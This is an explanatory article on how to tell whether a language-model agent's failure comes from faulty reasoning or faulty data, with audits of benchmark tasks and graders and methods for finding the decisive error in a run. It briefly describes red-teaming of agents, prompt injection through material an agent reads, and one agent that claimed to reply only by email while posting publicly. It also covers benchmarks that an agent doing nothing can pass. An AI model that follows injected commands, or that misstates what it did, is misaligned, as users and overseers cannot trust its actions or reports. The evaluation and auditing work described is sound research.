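# Reasoning gaps and data defects in language-model agents: how to tell which caused a failure and what to fix

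## What counts as a reasoning gap and what counts as a data defect

A language-model agent is a system built around a large language model, a neural network that has learned from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. The agent pursues a goal over several steps, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. At each step, it can call a tool such as a search engine or a company database, read what the tool returns, and pick its next action. When an agent fails, the cause is broadly either bad reasoning by the agent or bad data. The bad data may be in the test that scored the agent, the documents it read while working, or the examples the model learned from. Reasoning and data problems need different fixes. If an agent fails because a database held an old number, the number should be corrected and the model doesn't need retraining, but cleaning the database won't help if the model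 cannot plan.

The distinction is harder to draw than it sounds, and the difficulty shows up even in very simple cases.

### One stale number

In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) describe a workbench for reproducing agent failures. In one test, they asked five agents for the most recent figure for India's current population. In the unmodified run, a tool returned a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. They then replaced that response with the 2011 census count, 1,210,569,573, still labeled with its year, and kept the question and tools the same. Three agents presented the old count as current. One flagged the census as out of date and added a 2024 United Nations estimate, and the last answered from current UN data.

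Each of these agents consists of a model and a *harness*, the software around the model. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write an agent as H[M], a harness H applied to a model M. They say the harness turns raw tool output into something the model can read, assembles the prompt and history, runs the actions the model proposes, stores memory, handles retries and stopping, and enforces permissions and budgets. The full log of a run is its *trajectory*, which here consists of the question, the tool call, the record with its year, and the answer.

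The *grader* is the program, model or person that decides whether a run succeeded. For example, AgentCheck's rule for stale data passes an agent that flags uncertainty about the date. Some graders check the state of the world, not only the trajectory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that may write that it has booked a flight, when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A run that the grader marks as failed is a *recorded failure*. It counts as a *genuine failure* only if the verdict still holds after someone has checked the task and the grader.

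### Where the data can go wrong

A *data defect* is an error, an omission or an unrealistic feature in any of three bodies of data.

An agent can fail a task because the test itself is faulty. Anthropic describes tasks that ask for a script without naming a file path, while the hidden tests check for the script at one particular path. Under the rubric in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), this is a task issue, because an agent cannot see the tests and so must be able to find everything it needs in the prompt, the supplied files or standard domain knowledge.

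Defects can also occur in the inputs the agent reads while it works, such as the census record. Mazumder and Lia found that all five agents did worst on stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty tool responses, much worse than on timeouts and error codes. The best agent overall passed 29 of 40 such cases and the worst passed 13. Information can also be missing. In *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026), the agent could read a code repository of about 406,000 lines, but the order in which concurrent operations had run existed only in the live system's state. The agent's wrong hypotheses fitted everything it could see, but someone reading the trajectory without knowing what was missing could easily have blamed them on poor reasoning.

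Training data is the hardest to inspect for defects because the trajectory shows only the model's bad behavior. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) run a customer-service agent for food delivery. In *CARE*, they record for each model error whether similar situations were scarce in training, but they caution that scarcity alone does not explain an error.

Sandboxing can affect both sides of this division. Sandboxed data comes from a simulated or closed environment instead of the setting where the agent will work. If the sandbox is simpler than that setting, testing in it overstates the agent's ability, and training in it can teach habits that work only there. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) covers both testing and training. Its tests disturbed tool descriptions, actions and responses for 21 models and found a large, uneven drop in performance that bigger models did not consistently avoid. Training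 a small model on disturbed trajectories then closed about 27 percent of its gap on run-time failures, a kind of disturbance the training did not include.

A *reasoning gap* is a failure that persists when the task, the grader and the run-time inputs are all sound. The definition deliberately leaves out training data. A model may reason poorly because its training examples were wrong, thin or artificial, and it then has a reasoning gap caused by a data defect. An *architectural gap* is a reasoning gap that no feasible improvement in training data would close. Watching an agent reason badly is evidence of a reasoning gap, but it doesn't show whether the gap is architectural.

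### Three things called "architectural"

The word "architectural" has at least three meanings in this literature, and how much work a repair takes depends on which one a writer intends.

The word can also refer to the network. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in the usual design each position in the text can draw only on the positions before it, a restriction called causal masking. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), cites work on order effects, where the same facts in a different order produce a different answer. That work traces some of these effects to causal masking, independently of the data. If that is right, fixing them requires training a different network. Formal results about what transformers can compute concern the same sense of the word.

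A reasoning gap can mean a problem with the training objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down. In their survey, Song and colleagues report the view that next-token prediction favours completing familiar patterns over deliberate reasoning. The remedy in that case is to train the same network towards a different objective. They also say that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that human raters prefer, amplifies the raters' biases. This case is hard to separate from a data defect because the objective is based on the raters' judgements, which are data.

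In papers about agents, "reasoning" often refers instead to the decision procedure or the harness. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute long-horizon failures to a structural limitation in which the agent takes whichever next step looks best locally. They set multi-step questions over a graph of facts and supplied a portion of the graph guaranteed to contain a solution. They then varied the planning strategy while keeping the model and scoring fixed. This greedy strategy deteriorated quickly as questions needed more steps. Tracking several candidate paths helped a little, and simulating a few steps ahead held up much better. When the researchers forced a correct first step, the three strategies performed equally well. The remedy is to add a planning routine around the model without changing its weights.

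*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) uses "architectural cause" to describe accuracy lost because a framework makes the model write its plan in a fixed format, which weaker models often violate. A simple change, letting these models plan in free text, preserved or improved their accuracy. Harness repairs of this kind can recover a lot of lost performance. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), better handling of the interface between model and tools brought models to or above their published scores, within confidence intervals, in 61 of 66 cases.

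### What it means to cause a failure

A factor caused a failure if changing it alone would have produced success. This idea comes from interventionist theories of causation. *CausalFlow* (2026) applies it to single steps by replacing one step of a failed run, keeping everything before it, rerunning everything after it, and checking whether the run now succeeds.

Re-execution matters because a label read off a finished transcript cannot separate a cause from something that merely occurs alongside the failure, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. In one collection of attacks on agents that they measured, 84.9 percent of the successful attacks arrived through responses from online services, but 84.6 percent of the labelled tasks delivered the attack that way. The high share among successful attacks therefore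 doesn't show that this channel is more dangerous, and after adjustment the data showed no detectable effect of the channel in either direction.

Agents are also noisy, which complicates "would have produced success". Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, ran one unchanged agent seven times on the same 18 questions, and it met between 105 and 123 of 149 grading criteria. A single lucky rerun therefore proves little. The definition has to concern success rates over repeated runs. If F is the factor, f its actual value and f′ the corrected one, then F is a cause when

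P(success | do(F = f′)) > P(success | do(F = f)),

where do(·) means that the experimenter sets the value and holds the rest fixed. CausalFlow's score is looser than this, since it counts a step as responsible if even one of several attempted replacements succeeds.

In the population example, restoring the 2024 record gives the three failing agents the right number. The run also succeeds if the 2011 record stays and one of the two models that caught the date is swapped in. The old record and the model that ignored the year are both causes under this test, because removing either one prevents the failure. Swapping a whole model shows that the model mattered, but not which of its features did. Not every factor counts as a cause, however. Mazumder and Lia tried several harness fixes on the weakest agent, and it still passed only three or four of ten stale-data cases whichever they used.

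So the categories are not exclusive, and a table of causes need not add up to 100 percent, though it can be forced to. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) divides responsibility among steps with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could join. On an artificial example with two interacting steps and one idle one, the shares were 0.44, 0.45 and roughly zero. These shares describe joint responsibility fairly, but they don't show which of the two interacting steps is easier to repair.

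The same overlap appears in whole systems. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) improved travel-planning agents by letting a model rewrite the harness and by training small add-on weights, then tested combinations of the two. These are the scores on held-out tasks, using the better of two add-ons for each model. The researchers treat differences below 0.035 as noise in most comparisons.

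| Model | Neither change | New harness only | New weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.164 | 0.297 | 0.290 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.323 | 0.442 | 0.454 | 0.449 |

For the larger model, changing the harness or adding the weights closes the same gap, and doing both gains nothing more, so there is no answer to which of the two was at fault. The overlap is less surprising because the add-on weights were trained on runs under the new harness. These results are averages, so they don't show that the same individual runs changed outcome.

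The definition misses the opposite case, in which a run has two defects and either alone is enough to make it fail. Repairing one doesn't change the outcome, so neither passes the test, and the only way to find them is to repair both together. Galeone and colleagues encountered a similar case. Their automatic analyser predicted that correcting one decision in a run about the company with ticker CZR would have flipped the result of every later check. But in another run of the same question, the agent made that decision correctly and still failed all eight checks.

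### Where other writers draw the line

Several factors can qualify as the cause of a failure, so any scheme that gives each failure one label needs a rule for choosing among them, and that rule largely determines the label. Galeone and colleagues label failures by who would have to fix them. In one run, their agent opened a company's 2024 annual report although the 2025 report was in the same search results. This resembles the stale census case, but they attribute it to the agent's instructions because the remedy is an instruction to check the period. Of 20 failed runs, they assigned 13 to instructions, three to tools, four to the model and none to data. Four other language models, reading the same runs blind, named the same fault in 75 of 80 comparisons. When asked whose fault it was, they chose the model in 66 of 80 labels and the instructions once. They largely agreed on what had happened,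 but did not assign blame according to who would have to fix it.

Two broader schemes use the word "fundamental" in different senses. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break agents that had email accounts, chat access and control of their own machines. They call a failure *contingent* if better engineering would probably fix it, and *fundamental* if it may require "architectural rethinking". Their clearest fundamental case is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material the agent reads. The model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens, with no reliable way to tell them apart. Shapira and colleagues concede that the boundary between the two categories is not always clear. For example, one agent announced that it would reply only by email while it was posting in a public channel.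 Engineers can give it a private workspace, but it may still not keep track of who can see what.

Song and colleagues distinguish *fundamental* failures, which are usually intrinsic to the architecture and appear across many tasks, from *application-specific* ones, which are confined to particular domains. A third category, robustness, covers cases where small changes in wording alter the result. In practice, they seem to choose between the first two labels by how widely a failure appears. They class cognitive biases as fundamental, although they trace them to pre-training data and human feedback as well as causal masking. Failures to infer other people's beliefs count as application-specific, even though the paper attributes them partly to the architecture.

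Shapira and colleagues classify failures by how deep a repair they need, and Song and colleagues by how widely they do damage. Neither classification separates data problems from design problems. Better training data may fix a failure that the survey by Song and colleagues calls "fundamental", and a failure that Shapira and colleagues call "contingent" may have nothing to do with data, so the cause still has to be tested directly.

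### The order of the checks

The diagnosis starts by checking that the task and grader are sound, because a fault in either can mean the failure doesn't count. The next steps are to find where the run went wrong, repair the inputs and rerun it. If the agent still fails, the next step is to test its reasoning on clean data. Only then is it worth asking whether training data explains the gap, and after that whether the network, the objective or the decision procedure does.

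The early checks are faster, since rereading a task takes minutes and a training experiment may mean building several datasets and training a model on each. They also find the problem often enough to justify doing them first. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model scores zero over many attempts at a task, the most likely explanation is a broken task. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) reports that in 45 to 67 percent of episodes, three models asked a user a question, received the answer and then asked again. The harness had never shown them their own earlier question, and once it did, the behaviour fell to zero in both models the researchers retested. After the harness was repaired, fine-tuning on corrections for a different fault brought the repeated questions back in one model, this time because of a change in its weights. The researchers could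 tell the two causes apart only by intervening, because the symptom was the same.

Training on a failure before confirming its cause can also do harm. Jiang and colleagues send only confirmed model errors to training. They discard the label when the judge was wrong and assign none when the infrastructure broke, because a model trained on such cases would learn to work around a miscalibrated judge or a broken tool. Where they can, they rerun the case, varying the model, the instructions and the tools separately. If the reruns don't isolate one cause, they keep a "multi-cause" or "unknown" label.

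A drawback of checking in this order is that the first repair that works can hide a second cause. Restoring the 2024 record ends the investigation of one wrong answer about India, but the agent remains just as likely to misreport the next old record it meets. A team that expects old records in deployment should therefore make spotting them a separate task and continue to the later checks.

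## Checking that a recorded failure is real

Few teams have time to audit every recorded failure, and a task that a strong model never solves is an obvious place to start. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds that if agents succeed only on the hard tasks, there may be a shortcut.

### Auditing a single failure

The first check is whether there was a proper run to grade. *HWRE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents understand unfamiliar hardware designs, counts a run as invalid and leaves it out of the pass rate when a provider's safety filter, a crash or a sandbox fault stops it.

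The auditor then reads the task as the agent saw it, with the same prompt, files, tools and time limit, but without looking at the solution, because its choices start to look obvious once someone has seen it. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes many defects to this effect. People who write a task anchor on their own implementation and leave out details that seem obvious to them.

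Next, the auditor runs the reference solution, the answer supplied by the task's author, in the same environment and through the same grader. If it doesn't get full marks, something other than the agent is wrong. One scoring bug in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, gave the reference solution 0.706 instead of 1.000. Rerunning the reference solution also catches tasks that broke after release because a software package, web page or online service changed. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had to repair 28 of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and found this problem in 43 percent of those 28.

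Other runs whose correct grade is known can also test the grader. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) requires the grader to fail a run that does nothing and a run that states the right output without doing the work. The grader must also pass a correct answer in an accepted alternative spelling.

A task can pass such controls and still be unsound. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a system that creates test environments for diagnosing agents, ran a reference solution and a do-nothing control on each candidate task. Over 1,451 rounds of building, these runs eliminated 349 candidates. A review of each remaining task against its checker then eliminated another 638. The most common fault, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. The control runs miss such shortcuts because they don't attempt them. In 255 rounds, the checker enforced a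 requirement that the task did not state.

The auditor also has to check, for each requirement in the hidden tests, where the agent could have learned of it. In one Terminal-Bench task, the tests required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions didn't mention. Tu and colleagues describe a task that asked for drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, while the grading script searched the answer for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instructions would have failed. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), engineers rated 58 verdicts on coding tasks and judged five wrong. All five were fails, and in each case the task description had left out details that the grader required.

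Finally, the auditor replays the run by re-executing the agent's recorded actions from a clean start and grading the result. If the verdict changes, the fault is probably in the grader or the harness. Replay needs a log that shows which actions were the agent's, and some logs don't. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined 2,334 public records of agents handling airline bookings and found that 68 percent contained actions the grader had taken while working out the correct answer. In 58 of these, the agent had called no tools but the record showed the complete reference solution, so anyone diagnosing the run from its record would credit the agent with the grader's work.

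### Labelling the result

The audit gives each recorded failure one of four labels. The definitions below come from *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which uses the term "evaluator false negative" for a grader error. The last column adds the natural next step for each label.

| Label | When it applies | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine failure | The run does not satisfy the task, and a human grader would also reject it | Find where the agent went wrong |
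| Grader error | The outcome satisfies the task, but the grader rejects it | Fix the grader and regrade the saved run |
| Broken task | The task is infeasible, its reference answer is out of date, or the environment or harness blocks completion | Repair or retire the task, then rerun |
| Unclear | The available evidence cannot settle the matter | Collect fuller logs |

Buchanan and colleagues use three further categories for faults in the task, each with its own repair. If the instructions and the tests disagree, maintainers change them so that any solution to the task as written passes. If an external dependency has changed, they remove it or pin its version. If the environment's limits are too low, they raise them to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests need.

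Timeouts are easier to label once the reference solution has been run. If it finishes comfortably within the time limit, a timeout is a genuine failure under the stated rules. But the timeout shows only that the agent was too slow, and the agent might well have solved the task with more time. More than half of the failed attempts on the repaired Terminal-Bench ran out of time, and a longer limit closed a 20-point gap between harnesses running the same model, GPT-5.4.

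### 150 failed computer-use runs

In July 2026 Dong and colleagues audited a sample of 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, all by agents that operate websites and desktop software. They found that 15.3 percent of the verdicts were wrong (95 percent confidence interval 10.4 to 22.0). Grader errors accounted for 10.7 percent of the sample and broken tasks for 4.7 percent.

| Benchmark | Setting | Failed runs | Grader errors | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
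|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Desktop software | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Self-hosted websites | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | Websites, with images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | The live web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate for different reasons. WebArena's answer matching rejected acceptable answers, including a correct list of the five posts recommending a single book. AssistantBench's tasks depend on the open web, where agents encountered search engines that didn't work and CAPTCHAs that blocked them. One OSWorld task was to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

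WorkArena's grader checks the records in the business software directly, which may explain why the audit found no wrongly recorded failures. But the audit covered only 24 failures. If 10 percent of WorkArena's recorded failures were wrong, a sample of that size would still contain none of them about 8 percent of the time.

Raters labelled each run in two stages. They first chose one of the four labels and then, only for genuine failures, recorded what kind of mistake the agent had made. This order keeps the benchmark's faults from being counted as the agent's. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, labelled all 150 runs without seeing each other's answers. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs, also blind: all 74 on which the models had disagreed at either stage, and 30 on which they had agreed. The human labels were final for those 104 runs, with a majority vote where people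 disagreed. The other 46 runs kept the labels the models had agreed on.

The two models gave the same first-stage label in 92.7 percent of runs. That sounds better than it is, because most runs were genuine failures and two raters would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For the first stage it was 0.71, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 75 percent. For the second stage it was only 0.41, so people who use these diagnoses should expect more dispute about why an agent failed than about whether it did.

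Agreement between people and models was worse. On the 104 shared runs, which were deliberately chosen to be hard, kappa was 0.59 between the two human groups and 0.19 to 0.32 between people and models. The share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7 to 20.2 percent across raters. The 15.3 percent figure is therefore reasonable evidence that wrong verdicts are common, but the exact number depends a good deal on who judges the runs and what they can see. Without screenshots, one model found 8 grader errors instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

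An audit like this samples only runs marked "fail", so it can estimate how many of them had done the task, but it can't measure false successes. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks. If 10.7 percent of its 60 fails are grader errors, about six of them should have been passes, which would raise its score to about 46. But if six of its 40 passes are also wrong, its true score is still about 40. Telling these cases apart requires a second sample, drawn from the passes.

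### OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks

In SWE-bench Verified, an agent receives a real bug report from an open-source project and writes a fix, which hidden tests grade. Each of the 500 tasks had passed a review by three software engineers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them.

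In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. One task was to improve the diagrams from a Python tool, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. A correct fix that used another name crashed the tests. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked functionality that the description left out. One mathematics task was based on a fix that solved three separate problems. Its description mentioned only one of them, but the tests checked all three. The remaining 5.1 percent had miscellaneous faults.

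The 59.4 percent covers only the audited tasks, which were picked because o3 found them difficult. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16 percent, and the unaudited tasks may include more defective ones. For diagnosis, 59.4 percent is the relevant figure because a strong model's failures are concentrated in these difficult tasks.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later audited the 731 tasks in the benchmark's public set. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and these were reviewed twice. In one review, investigator agents examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken, or 27.4 percent of the public set. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated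 that roughly 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The real share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

The audit sorted most of the defects into four types:

- Overly strict tests enforce implementation details that the prompt does not give.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
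- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Low-coverage tests raise scores, and the other defects tend to lower them. That both kinds matter follows from simple arithmetic. The best models passed 80.3 percent of the tasks. If 30 percent of tasks are broken, the two shares add up to more than 100 percent, so they must overlap:

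P(broken and passed) ≥ 0.30 + 0.803 − 1 = 0.103.

At least about 10 percent of the benchmark's tasks, or about 75, are broken but were still passed. The minimum is 7.7 percent using the investigator agents' count and 14.4 percent using the engineers' count. The true overlap may be much larger, because the calculation assumes that every failure falls on a broken task.

That assumption is extreme but consistent with the numbers. A pass rate of 80.3 percent leaves about 144 failed tasks, and if 30 percent of tasks are broken, that is about 219 tasks, so broken tasks could in principle account for every remaining failure. A top model's failure on SWE-Bench Pro is therefore weak evidence about its reasoning until someone has checked the task.

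An agent can pass a broken task because the tests are too lax, or because it guesses or remembers the unstated detail. *Contamination* means that a model's training data included the test material. It distorts scores, especially on tasks with hidden requirements, which the model may meet from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning that the parameter was introduced around version 4.1 of the software.

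OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, over up to 15 turns per task, to see what they remembered. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did so given only a task's identifier. An agent that has seen the answer can meet a requirement that is missing from the task description, while an agent working from the description alone fails. When one model passes such a task and another fails, the difference may have nothing to do with reasoning.

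### Errors that raise scores

Zhu and colleagues turned the known problems with agent benchmarks into an Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which rests on two conditions. An agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure, and the grader should report success if and only if the agent completed the task. Seven of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed broke the first condition, and seven broke the second.

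In τ-bench, agents serve simulated customers. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counts these as solved if the agent leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38 percent of the airline tasks, more than the 35 percent scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

Benchmark defects can also make scores too low. Websites had changed since OSWorld's release, which broke 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks and reduced the measured performance of a leading open-source agent by 28 points. A team that knows only that a benchmark has defects can't tell whether its scores are too high or too low.

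The harness can also inflate scores. To work out the right answer, τ-bench's grader resets the database, carries out the reference solution in it and doesn't restore it afterwards. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own program, which has already read what it needs. Chen connected the benchmark to a different harness that scored each run afterwards, so it read the state left by the reference solution. The database check passed 4,194 of 4,320 runs. When Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database, 2,883 passed, and overall success fell from 94.3 to 65.5 percent. Individual agents lost between 24 and 34 points, enough to change which one came first. Chen attributes the mistake to the new harness, though the grader's side effect made it possible.

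### Runs that the grader skipped

A case from November 2026 shows how easily a grading fault can be mistaken for a finding about agents. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks under two harnesses: Tool-Calling, written for the benchmark, and the Generalist, meant for any task. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower overall and did worse with eight of the nine models. This looked like evidence that general-purpose agents are less accurate.

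Liu traced the gap to how conversations ended. The benchmark grades a run only when the agent calls a closing tool or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often finished its work, sent a last message and exited without either happening. In those runs, the database check never ran and the leaderboard recorded a zero. The grader had graded 98 percent of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51 percent of the Generalist's.

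Liu graded the missing runs from their logs using the benchmark's own rule, without rerunning any agents. The Generalist's score rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which closed the overall gap. The Generalist still trails with seven of the nine models, usually by a few points, a difference too small to confirm with these data.

Most of the gain came from tasks that only require looking something up. On those, an untouched database counts as a pass, which is the leniency that Zhu and colleagues had criticised. So the tie shows that the two harnesses do about equally well under a lenient rule. On tasks that required a change to the database, where an agent that does nothing fails, the Generalist improved less, from 0.28 to 0.33. The evidence for that improvement is stronger, because all 23 newly passed runs contain the required change among the agent's own actions.

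The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced the finding and now mark the Generalist's airline scores as a lower bound, but the archived numbers haven't changed. Liu suggests printing beside each score the share of runs that reached the grader. A label such as "Accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have kept most readers from drawing the wrong conclusion.

### Automated auditors

People are slow at this work and miss things, so several groups have tried to automate it. Tu and colleagues' tool, BenchGuard, uses a language model to look for contradictions among a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment settings. Auditing 50 complex biology tasks with five models cost less than $15. BenchGuard also found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that its creators later confirmed, even though that benchmark had already been through several rounds of expert review.

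*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* describes a similar tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, whose auditor can also open files and run commands. It flagged suspected major issues in 25.7 percent of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. When people checked 56 of the major findings, they fully confirmed 73 percent and at least partly confirmed 91 percent.

The table compares the defects such tools found with lists of defects that people wrote or approved. Recall is the share of listed defects that the tool found, and precision is the share of its findings that were on the list.

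| Tool | Compared with | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchGuard, one model | 24 issues that experts corrected in BIXBench | 54.2% | 38.7% |
| Auto Benchmark Audit | The same 24 issues | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| Auto Benchmark Audit | 21 issues that maintainers fixed in Terminal-Bench 2 | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Workflow of Buchanan and colleagues | 28 tasks repaired in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 71.4% | 57.1% |

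Combining all five models raises BenchGuard's recall on the BIXBench issues to 83.3 percent. The precision figures are probably too low, because a real defect that the experts overlooked counts as a false positive. The last row overstates performance, because the workflow's output was used to help decide which tasks needed repair. The results suggest that a single automated pass finds somewhat more than half of the defects that people find, and also flags many other possible defects that someone still has to check.

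These tools miss some kinds of defect more than others. An auditor that reads only the task files caught on average about half of the major issues that Auto Benchmark Audit found when it could also read records of actual runs. The tools can also miss lax tests. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, engineers picked low coverage as the most common issue for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, while the investigator agents did so for 4.1 percent. A tool that inspects tasks would have had little chance of noticing the Generalist's missing grades, because the fault lay in how one harness ended its conversations.

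Two models often agree with each other, but that doesn't show they are right. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Code and Codex agreed on tasks' main categories with a kappa of 0.80, which Buchanan and colleagues caution is a measure of consistency, not correctness. OpenAI found that its engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' categories in 74 percent of cases. These tools are good enough to decide which tasks a person should look at first, but not to retire a task by themselves.

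*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) goes further and replaces the grader altogether. A coding agent writes a new grader from the task alone, without the reference solution. On tasks whose official graders had first passed a set of checks, the new graders' agreement with the official verdicts ranged from a kappa of 0.79 on customer-service tasks to 0.47 on Terminal-Bench. When the new graders erred, they mostly rejected correct work, so a team that relied on them would add false failures to its records.

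One useful check they applied to the official graders is to delete one test at a time and see whether the verdict changes for any of a set of prepared right and wrong answers. If no verdict changes, the prepared answers don't show that the deleted test works.

When builders do this checking in advance, most recorded failures seem to be real. In *ProbeAgent*, whose environments had passed both the control runs and the review, 95.0 percent of 940 failures concerned the task itself, 3.1 percent concerned the harness, and 1.9 percent concerned formatting.

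## Finding the step where the run went wrong

Once checks have ruled out the task and grader as the cause of a failure, the next job is to find the step that caused it, which researchers call *failure attribution*. The usual target is the *decisive error*, the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the run succeed. An ordinary program throws an exception at the point of failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that an agent can instead make a bad early decision whose consequences appear only many steps later.

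### From a crash at step 12 back to step 4

Suppose a customer called Maria Lopez asks a shop's agent to refund an order and gives her email address. In steps 1 to 3, the agent reads the request, checks the refund policy and opens the customer database. At step 4 it searches by name and retrieves the record of a different Maria Lopez. In steps 5 to 11 it works out the amount, drafts a confirmation and adds a note to the account. At step 12 it calls the refund tool, which crashes because the order doesn't belong to that account.

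The log's only error message is at step 12, but the run went wrong at step 4, where the agent retrieved the wrong record. Step 12 used the account number from that record, and nothing before step 4 was wrong. If the agent retrieves the right record at step 4 and carries on as before, the refund goes through. A developer who looked only at step 12 might make the refund tool handle missing orders more gracefully, which would stop the crash but leave Maria without a refund.

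The step has to be *mistaken*, because a developer could also rescue the run by adding a hint at step 2, where the agent did nothing wrong. It also has to be the *earliest* such step. Suppose the agent saw the account's email address at step 9 and failed to notice that it didn't match. Correcting step 9 would also have saved the run, but the definition still selects step 4 because it came first. A developer might reasonably prefer to add a check at step 9 anyway.

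Many real failures involve no crash. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-planning run in which an agent mistook nightly lodging prices for two-night totals at step 73. A later check corrected the food and activity budget but left the lodging total wrong. Across the paper's 1,140 failed runs, the median run continued for 48 steps after its decisive error, and 28.4 percent continued for more than 100.

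An investigator can also trace an error back too far. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of agents counting the films that two top-ten lists shared. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, another compared the lists at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The retrieved table contained the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, so the retrieval was sound and the decisive error was the comparison at step 16.

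### Ways of searching a run

Researchers have tested most search methods on Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, in which human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Three simple methods serve as baselines:

- **All at once:** a language model reads the whole log and names the step.
- **Step by step:** the model moves through the log in order and judges each step in the light of the steps before it.
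- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then splits that half again. A run of 156 steps needs about eight such decisions.

Programmers use binary search to find the change that broke a program, and it works well because they can test the program at each midpoint. Here the model only guesses which half of the run contains the error, and one wrong early guess rules out the faulty step.

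DeFA, Deng and colleagues' method, maps how information moved through the run. A model links each tool request to its result, each instruction to the step that carried it out, and each fact or conclusion to the later steps that used it. For long runs, the model works on one segment at a time, with summaries of the rest. It then lists steps that may have violated the task, and traces where each possible error came from and whether later steps adopted, amplified or corrected it. Finally, it compares these candidates by checking whether a correct alternative was available at that point and would have made the run succeed.

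RCTA, the method in *LongRCA Bench*, also collects candidate steps, but it pairs each one with any earlier instruction in the log that the agent was following. If that instruction already contained the error and the agent followed it faithfully, the instruction is the decisive step.

The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method found the exact step. The first two columns show the range over three models, and the last uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The middle column comes from *Who&When Pro*, which replayed the start of a successful run and then injected an error, so the location of the fault is known.

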